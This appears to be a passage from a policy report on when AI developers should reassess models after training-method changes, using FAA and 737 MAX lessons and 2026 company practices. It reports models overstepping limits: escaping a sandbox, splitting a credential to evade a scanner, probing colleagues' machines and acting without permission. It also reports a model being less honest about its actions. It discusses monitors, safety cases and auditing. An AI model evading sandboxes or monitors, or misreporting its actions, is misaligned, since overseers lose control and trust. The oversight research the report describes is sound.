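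eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* gives two conditions that automatically make a change significant. One is that the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction. The other is that the assumptions used for certification are no longer valid. The FAA must also consider the change together with all relevant earlier design changes, which should prevent a manufacturer from reaching a very different aircraft through a series of small steps.

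Even for a significant change, the manufacturer can use older standards for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. If a design feature is so novel that current standards don't cover it adequately, the FAA can set special conditions. The FAA records the applicable standards on a public data sheet. Applying these rules takes considerable judgement, and the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) provides guidance.

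### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 under an amended type certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

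Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The most detailed account of its certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. But some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension.

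The FAA's specialists had little reason to look for the revision to MCAS. AIN (2020) reported, from a timeline of the certification by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA concentrated on the larger engines, the new spoilers and the landing gear. Courthouse News reported from the same timeline that FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not.

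Some of Boeing's assumptions also needed another look. The company assumed that a pilot would correct a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

*0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees*,

which Boeing considered manageable. A pilot who took eight seconds would have to correct about 2.2 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and it cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

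The rule's focus on areas affected by a change caused another problem. The sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it. But the sensor affected MCAS, and both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between the two. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover areas that *affect* a change.

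The reviewers nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. They found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects or interactions between systems, even though it requires the FAA to consider earlier changes. Key terms such as "substantial" and "affect" had no clear definition, and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. The guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural alterations and did not count software changes. Intervals based on compute can similarly miss changes in training method.

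FAA staffing made these problems harder to catch. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's programmes. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more. It first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated that review too.

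The best support for a method trigger in this case is the reviewers' argument about novelty. They noted that other aviation authorities publish guidelines for choosing what to examine directly, typically based on how critical an item is, how new it is, and past experience. They thought MCAS should have counted as new because it differed in important ways from the version on an earlier Boeing tanker. If FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have required a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main pitch control. The reviewers made this judgement with hindsight, but they had seen the documents.

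Changing the rule has taken years. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in a 2021 audit, and the audit's web page still listed the one to update the changed product rule as open in 2026. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still proposing definitions of "significant change", "substantial change" and "assumptions used for certification". Aviation experts are still defining these terms more than 25 years after the rule was issued, so AI developers are unlikely to define a new training method precisely at the first attempt.

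### What would carry over to AI training

These rules compare a change with a detailed description of an approved product. A nuclear operator can judge whether a new pump makes an accident more likely because engineers have described the old pump and analysed the accident. A frontier AI developer has much less to compare a change with. Its last assessment shows how the model did on certain tests, but nobody has a complete list of the ways the model could cause harm or knows how likely each one is.

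The nuclear tests based on a "minimal" increase would therefore be very hard to apply to a training run, because the developer would have to forecast the model's new abilities and then estimate how much they would change the frequency of an accident. The test for a new *type* of accident is easier to apply. Before a run, staff can ask whether it might give the model a way to cause serious harm that the last assessment didn't cover, and they can answer without a numerical estimate.

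Predetermined change control plans have a similar limitation. Unlike the stroke software, a language model doesn't have a single job that a test can measure. A training run meant to improve its debugging could also make it better at breaking into networks, and the plan's tests would catch this only if whoever wrote the plan had thought to include that skill.

A narrow plan might still work, but only for familiar kinds of training. Khatri and colleagues could forecast the results of more RL when the recipe stayed the same, so a developer might agree in advance to a plan that allows up to four times as much RL with the same recipe and environments. Their forecasts were for problems similar to those in training, so the plan would also need limits on the model's scores in a few dangerous-capability tests.

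The plans are still worth copying in one respect, since any change they leave out gets the ordinary review. The sample clause in the previous section lists the changes that require reassessment, so a method that nobody foresaw goes through without one. If the clause listed exempt changes instead, that method would be reviewed. But this could be expensive. If the company with 50 runs a year could justify exempting only ten of them, it would face 40 assessments, as many as under the broad definition.

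Aviation's test of whether the certification assumptions still hold seems more promising. A developer could list the assumptions behind its last assessment, such as that the model had never trained in a terminal or that its tasks took less than an hour. A planned training run that broke one of these assumptions would require a reassessment. The list would fit naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

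The 737 MAX shows that checking the list once is not enough. Boeing extended MCAS after the certification project had begun, and the documents were not kept up to date. Training plans can also change during a run, as R1-Zero's token limit did. The sample clause requires a comparison only before a run starts, but it should also require one whenever the developer changes the plan mid-run.

Record-keeping carries over with the fewest changes because it doesn't depend on a stable design or known failure modes. For each training run without a reassessment, the developer would record what was different, why it decided against testing, and what it expected the model to gain. At the next scheduled assessment, staff can compare the results with those expectations. If a supposedly routine run turns out to have improved a dangerous skill, the developer has a clear example of a change it missed.

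The nuclear rule would need two adjustments. The records should include runs that the developer dismisses at the first screening, since the most serious mistakes may happen there. A summary every 24 months would be far too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year, so every six months, matching the backstop interval, would make more sense. If each record took half a day, 50 runs a year would require 25 working days, compared with 12 weeks of testing under the narrow definition.

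Inspecting decisions afterward would also work for AI models, though it would protect people less than it does at a power plant. An inspector who finds that an operator misclassified a pump replacement can have the old pump put back. A developer can withdraw a model from its service but can't recall weights that others have already downloaded or undo an attack, so inspection would mostly improve later classifications. Outside inspectors would need access to the records and, the FAA's experience suggests, enough specialists to understand them. With a small staff, they would probably do better to examine a sample of decisions closely than to approve every one.

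## What happens when the trigger fires

Suppose the developer in the opening example goes ahead with its small run of RL in a terminal. The method trigger requires a reassessment, but it is hard to say when to do it. Before the run there is nothing new to test, and by the end the model may have spent weeks using whatever skills it has picked up.

The developer can spread the reassessment over the whole training run. The research team gives notice of the new method, tries it on a small scale and forecasts its effect. Testers check the model during training and assess it fully at the end, and senior staff then decide whether to continue, hold or add safeguards. Companies already carry out most of these steps in some form, though usually for reasons other than a new method.

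### Notice and a pilot

The notice can be a short description of the model, the learning signal, the tools, the planned compute and how these differ from the training covered by the last full assessment. Its main benefit is giving testers time to prepare, since they may need longer to build a suitable test than the researchers need to train the model. It provides no evidence about what the model will learn.

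A team may also forget to send a notice. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, could prevent this because it can halt any research job that relies on a model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job requests an ID, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. OpenAI requires staff to link an approved safety case to every research job that uses a model as an agent. A developer could similarly refuse an ID to any job without a notice.

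A distillation run might never reach the check, because fine-tuning a model on stored examples doesn't require that model to generate anything. A valid ID also doesn't show that the notice describes the run accurately.

For the pilot, researchers apply a little of the new training in a closed environment and test the model before and after. This gives them the same kind of evidence as the R1-Zero comparison, but for their own model and before most of the training. They could save money by using a smaller model, but some methods help large models much more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

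A pilot may also be too short to show much. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the exemption in the sample clause would allow less than 3% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. And a model that fails every test in the pilot may still have some of the skill. Suppose testers give it 50 attempts at breaking into a practice network and it fails each time. Its true success rate could still be about 6%, because

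*(1 − 0.06)^50 ≈ 0.05*,

which means that a model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in twenty. An attacker who also had 50 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The forecast

Next, the team writes down how it expects the full run to change the model's scores on dangerous-capability tests. Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of an RL run from the earlier part, but a pilot may stop before the curve's ceiling is clear. The table compares the made-up curve from the discussion of RL scaling, which has a ceiling of 60%, with one that has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 19,375 GPU-hours. Both curves start at 20% and have *B* = 1.

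| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score if the ceiling is 60% | Score if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| 2,500 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 43.8% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 67.2% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 82.4% |

On a test of 500 questions, scores between 20% and 30% have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The team therefore can't distinguish the two curves with a pilot of 2,500 GPU-hours, even though the curves end almost 25 points apart. It would have to extend the pilot to at least 10,000 GPU-hours to see a difference, and by then the model would have made a large part of its gain.

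The forecast here should be a range. If the company requires stronger safeguards at 60%, a run of 40,000 GPU-hours might end above or below that level, so the safeguards should be ready before the run starts. The team should also decide in advance what score would make it stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommends that companies set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if those measures are not in place.

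A written forecast is also useful when it's wrong. If the model scores well above the forecast range, the team knows it doesn't understand the new method, even if the score isn't high enough to be dangerous. But the team can forecast only the skills and behaviour it has thought to measure.

### Checks during the run

Developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and testers can run light automated tests on them. METR's comparison of company policies lists training as one of the usual times for evaluation, along with the periods before and after deployment.

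Checks protect better when they happen more often and the results come back sooner. Suppose a run lasts 20 days, with a check every five days and results two days later. A model that becomes dangerous just after one check could train for another seven days before anyone knew. The developer could instead pause training while it waits for each result, which would add six days to the run because there are three checks before the end.

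Regular checks can miss a late change. For example, a check three-quarters of the way through R1-Zero's training run would have come 400 steps before DeepSeek doubled the token limit. Changes to the training plan should therefore prompt extra checks.

The model may also learn to recognise the tests. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advises developers to track this and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also advises hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If graders could penalise a suspicious thought, the model might learn to stop writing such thoughts down, and testers would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

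Developers can also watch what the model does in its training tasks. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. It expected them to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The model could therefore continue for up to an hour. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's tool is meant to act sooner by blocking apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ending the task and alerting a person.

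This kind of monitoring reveals little about skills that the training tasks never require. A model could become much better at planning a biological attack while behaving perfectly in a software environment.

### The full assessment

When training ends, testers repeat the full assessment. They also redo the elicitation, searching for the prompts, tools and time limits that get the best performance from the new model, because the old settings suited its predecessor. A model that has learned to reason at length will look weak if a test cuts it off early, and a model trained in a terminal may look no better than before if the test doesn't provide one.

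The tests may also be unsuitable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some employees use the model under monitoring and found unwanted behaviour that its existing deployment evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. A test that stopped after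 30 minutes would not have recorded the escape.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the code ran. OpenAI's approval system evaluated actions one at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable alone, so a suitable test would have had to evaluate the whole sequence.

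OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause the task, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason for exploring other running machines and trying to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored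 limited internal access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is useful evidence that old evaluations can miss what a new kind of model does, but only moderate evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases or the share the safeguards caught, and it chose the cases from failures it already knew about. The replay also couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly.

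The case only weakly supports a method trigger. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model's training differed from earlier training, apart from its purpose. If the tasks were more than four times as long, the sample clause would have required a reassessment. But OpenAI already had evaluations, and running them earlier would have achieved little. The trigger would have helped only if the notice had led someone to ask whether tests designed for short tasks still made sense.

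The failures appeared during limited, monitored use instead, so the full assessment should probably include a period of such use. This has risks too. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. The leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it.

### Continue, hold or add safeguards

The developer now has a pilot, a forecast, results from several checkpoints and a full assessment, and these may conflict. If the model is clearly below every threshold and behaved as expected, the developer can continue and use the result as its new baseline. If the tests gave inconsistent results, or the model did much better than forecast, it makes more sense to pause until someone can explain why.

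A developer can put a model on hold without stopping all work on it. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, from Sambad English, reports that Anthropic limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what people intend. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. But OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a developer saves a copy of the model before a training run and the run fails, it can return to that copy and lose only the later training.

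If the developer adds safeguards, it has to test those too. OpenAI's replay is a reasonable start, but testers should also try situations the safeguards' designers have not seen. Otherwise they may only confirm that the safeguards stop the failures the designers had in mind.

Commercial pressure is probably the main weakness at this stage. The company has already paid for the run, and customers or colleagues may be waiting for the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, but senior management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If management agreed to a stopping score before the run, a bad result would at least be harder to explain away.

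### What OpenAI did in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier-model jobs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tested its research environments for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

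OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This closely resembles the pilot step, in which evidence from small runs informs a decision about a large one. But in the announcement, OpenAI doesn't report what it found in the smaller runs or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

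The pause followed an incident and evidence about capability, and OpenAI did not cite a new training method as a reason. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), and also pointed to the cyber capabilities of its coming Astra model. Its policy requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level. A method trigger might have led to an earlier pause, but only if the models' training had included something that counted as new.

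In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use of Astra. The rule applied to a particular model at a particular stage, whatever its training method.

Another pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

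At the end of that month, OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier RL, under which a team should make a safety case before starting or continuing a run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI wants a similar argument earlier, because a model can cause harm during training.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The chief scientist and senior research and safety leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert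 in time, the run pauses automatically, which is stricter than the August arrangement.

The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. This condition resembles the aviation test of whether the certification assumptions still hold. It would work as a trigger for changes in training method if the safety case listed the known training methods among its assumptions.

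OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management, and would count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That last change seems right for a new training method, since a blocked escape attempt can reveal a change in behaviour before it does damage.

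On 18 November, OpenAI described what it considers in its safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. The company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. It also now thinks frontier training should be done without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems.

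A stage review can miss a new method because a model could go through several kinds of training within the research stage. The September guidelines close much of this gap by requiring a safety case for every frontier RL run. But they cover only RL, so distillation or a new modality might not trigger a separate review until the model was ready for employees to use.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

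In August 2026, Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk RL environments after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. A hold on a training run needs a similar end condition. Without one, the hold may end because people lose patience, or continue after the reason for it has gone.

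Anthropic's pause covered particular environments, so it was closer to a method trigger than a halt to all training would have been. But the company chose those environments because they were risky, and a risky environment isn't necessarily new.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development has to slow down enough to navigate its risks safely, though he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January and continued with smaller research projects. Amodei said the delay was a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and that the company would extend it if the safety work was not satisfactory by January.

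The company also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop an even more powerful successor. Sambad English reported that the wait was meant to give researchers time to examine the model first. It begins when a more capable model exists, so it works more like a capability trigger. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimates, 14 days is enough to compare the model with an older one and often enough for a bottleneck assessment. But Anthropic's earlier policy allowed about a month for full tests and a decision, and new tests like the ones OpenAI built for its long-running model could take longer. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, which would leave much more time for testing.

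Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to the method trigger than anything OpenAI describes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses the safety and monitorability of "significant algorithmic advances" before incorporating them into training. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The measure shares the proposal's two main features: a new technique triggers the assessment, and the assessment comes before the company uses the technique in training.

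The differences are in the assessment's scope and subject. New data or another modality might not count as an algorithmic advance, and someone has to decide which advances are significant. A technique could be easy to monitor and still make a model much better at something dangerous. Mathur doesn't say in the report which tests Anthropic uses or whether Anthropic has ever rejected an advance because of them.

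All these descriptions of internal practice originally come from the companies. They show that developers can halt large runs and hold back models, but give little evidence of how well the reviews work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has since arranged for METR to assess the alignment and monitoring of its largest RL run, which could be a better test.

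### What the procedure costs

Monitoring is the only step with a published compute estimate. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, so if generating attempts takes half of an RL run's compute, monitoring adds about 10% to the run. Even if all of R1-Zero's training had been inference, monitoring it at that rate would have taken about 20,000 chip-hours, or 0.7% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. The share would be larger for a developer that now uses much more compute for RL, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

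Delay is probably the greater burden. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security standards but gave no figure. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei considered that delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead.

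A reassessment for one new method should require far fewer resources than this, because the developer can continue other work and reuse the containment and monitoring it already has. The new tests are harder to plan for. Some of OpenAI's came from failures nobody had anticipated, and a developer can't schedule when it will discover such failures.

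## How an outsider could check that a method changed

Large training runs can be detected from chip purchases and electricity use, but a new reward function may be only a few dozen lines of code on the company's own servers. Training with it uses the same chips and about the same power. An outsider could find out that a developer had used another 100,000 chip-hours without knowing what the developer had trained the model to do.

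People with access to internal data can learn much more than they could from electricity bills. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed employees and saw data on training and compute, as well as results for unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. They were also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported.

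The public can't check the conclusion, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Evidence of a new training method has the same problem, because competitors would most like to see the details that would prove the change.

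### The records an auditor would need

Five kinds of record would cover most of what an auditor needs to know about the training method. Large developers probably have much of this material already, because their engineers need it to repeat experiments and fix bugs.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of training runs | Which runs took place, in what order, and which saved model each one started from | Runs that nobody registered |
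| Configuration and code history | Which learning signal, grader and settings each run was meant to use | Differences between the settings and what the software actually did |
| Inventory of environments and graders | Which tasks and tools the model trained on, and how the software scored it | New skills hidden under a familiar label |
| Compute ledger | How much compute went to pretraining, to RL and to generating attempts | What the RL taught |
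| Evaluation logs | When the model's abilities or behaviour changed | Why they changed |

The register matters most, since an auditor can't ask about a run without knowing it exists. Staff who fill in a register by hand will forget things, so the software that starts each job should create the entry. OpenAI's Control Room, which already gives every research job an ID, could do this. If each entry also records the checkpoint the run produced, an auditor can trace a released model back to its base model and look for gaps.

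An auditor can use the compute ledger to detect a missing run, but only by accepting very few unexplained hours. DeepSeek used about 2.88 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining and R1-Zero together. Suppose an auditor compared the hours in such a company's ledger with the hours its machines had worked, and accepted a 5% difference as ordinary waste. That would allow 144,000 unexplained hours, more than the 101,000 that R1-Zero took. The tolerance would have to be below 3.5% to rule out a hidden run of that size. Failed jobs and tests could easily use more than 3.5% of the hours, so the ledger has to include them.

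Configuration history is the most direct evidence of method. Version-control systems store each change to the code with its date and author. An auditor can compare the files behind the last assessed model with those for the new run, and a different grader should show up as a changed line. When the run starts, the developer can give the auditor a hash of the files, a short fingerprint calculated from their contents, so that later edits can be detected. Changing a single character would produce a different hash. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so the developer can keep the files private unless the auditor later asks to see them.

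The auditor would have to read a random sample of the tasks as well as the names in the inventory. An entry such as "software repair, 1,050 environments" could include 50 that teach the model to break into a server and patch it afterwards. Evaluation logs give only indirect evidence. A sudden rise in a hacking score halfway through a run suggests that something changed, but the cause could just be a longer token limit.

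### Honest records that were wrong

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule against showing graders a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, in part of the RL for several recent models. OpenAI discovered the error when it built a system to detect it and scanned earlier training runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an outside safety group that saw a draft of the disclosure.

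Engineers filling in a register honestly during those runs would have wrongly recorded that the graders saw only the final output, because that was what they believed. A method trigger based on the register would not have required a reassessment, and an auditor who read only the register would have found nothing unusual.

Outsiders who judged the training by its results were also mistaken. Before the disclosure, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe planned misbehaviour in their reasoning. That was a reasonable inference from the models' behaviour, but it could not reveal an error affecting a small part of the training.

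The error affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models involved. To look for damage, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. It also measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and this measure stayed fairly constant. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and found no effect on the same measure.

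Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused him. His remaining worry was about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score each time. That would be

*1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%*

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review puts the product ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) A run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million, would contain around 80 of them. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average monitoring score. Whether 80 would be enough, or however many a much larger run contains, depends on the amount of RL, which OpenAI left out of its post because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this the most important fact missing from it. An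 auditor with the compute ledger would have had the number.

He also said the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers. He wasn't accusing the company of concealment, because it had answered his most important questions by adding information to the post. But an auditor who has to rule out concealment would need the underlying data.

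Anthropic made the same kind of error on a larger scale. Its reward functions received the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. As a simple remedy for the larger fault, Redwood Research suggested reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received.

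The pass@k formula also gives the chance of finding at least one faulty sample if *p* is the share of samples that are faulty and *k* is the number of samples read.

| Share of faulty samples | Chance of finding one in 100 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.01% (Opus 4.6, at most) | 1% | about 30,000 |

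A person could read 200 samples in a few days, but 30,000 would need software. Redwood proposed an automatic test in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a stored attempt and scores it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must have access to the reasoning. Redwood had not seen Anthropic's systems, but guessed that noticing the fault in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check for new environments would have taken a couple of weeks.

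The same approach could help with a method trigger. Stored attempts show which tools a model used, how many actions it took and whether it received images. Software could compare them with attempts from the last assessed model and report any new class of tool or a fourfold increase in length, whatever the register stated. The comparison would be less useful for detecting a change of grader, since two graders can give an answer the same score for different reasons.

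### Replaying part of a training run

An auditor who doesn't trust the stored records can test whether the training they describe would really have produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their aim was to let a developer prove which data had produced a set of weights. In outline, the check works as follows:

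1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the code, the order of the data and the random numbers used.
2. It gives the auditor hashes of all of these, so it can't alter them later.
3. The auditor chooses some of the segments between checkpoints, and the developer can't predict which.
4. The auditor repeats the training in each chosen segment and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two should match closely, though rarely perfectly, because chips can round numbers in a slightly different order each time.

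Checking a developer's account by repeating randomly chosen segments of training takes a lot of compute. Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 equal segments and hides that it added another kind of training in one of them. Repeating 50 random segments would use 5% of the original compute and have only a 5% chance of including the misreported one. The auditor would do better to start with segments in which the weights changed unusually far, although a short period of RL might not stand out.

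An auditor can check many more segments with a test that takes far less compute than repeating the training. A model briefly predicts text better just after training on it, so the auditor measures the model's prediction error on the data the developer claims to have used, before and after the segment. If the error falls no more than it does on similar text the model never saw, the claim is probably false.

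Both tests give evidence about method as well as quantity, because the auditor has to use the claimed learning signal and data to reproduce the checkpoint. But the researchers worked with small language models learning to predict text. RL is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training material, with some randomness, and its environment may include websites that have since changed. The second test would probably also be weaker for RL, because a model already predicts its own attempts well.

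An auditor could avoid some of this by splitting the check in two. The developer would store every attempt and its score. The auditor would rerun the grader on a sample of attempts to see whether the scores matched, then repeat only the weight updates. The stored attempts would take up little space. R1-Zero's would total about 211 billion tokens if every attempt ran to its maximum length, which is less than a terabyte at four bytes per token. Rerunning the grader would also show what information it received, which might have exposed the chain-of-thought error. No one appears to have published a demonstration of such a check on a frontier RL run.

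The developer also has to show its data and weights to whoever does the replay. To avoid this, researchers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the inputs. Another proposal is to use secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where an auditor's program could examine the data without anyone copying it out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) judges that such tools probably have to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

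### Signals from the data centre

Workload classification is an attempt to identify what kind of job a group of chips is running without looking at the code or data. The observer might measure power use, memory activity and traffic between machines. In pretraining, thousands of chips typically repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results for weeks. In RL, some chips generate attempts while others update the weights, and generating attempts looks much like answering customers' questions.

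These signals could therefore help an auditor check the split between pretraining and RL in the compute ledger. If a company reported no RL for a month in which half its training cluster had alternated between generating text and updating weights, the auditor would have reason to question the report. The signals are probably much less useful for detecting the changes that matter most here. RL on mathematics problems and RL on hacking exercises can involve the same model, the same chips and attempts of the same length, so they may look identical from outside. A switch to a new grader might not be visible at all.

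False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are RL, and a classifier is right 95% of the time. It would flag 19 of the 20 RL jobs, but also 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings would still be useful if the auditor could look up each flagged job in the register, but as the only evidence they would cause a lot of pointless arguments. Ordinary engineering changes could also alter the signals, and a classifier that worked on last year's training software might need new examples.

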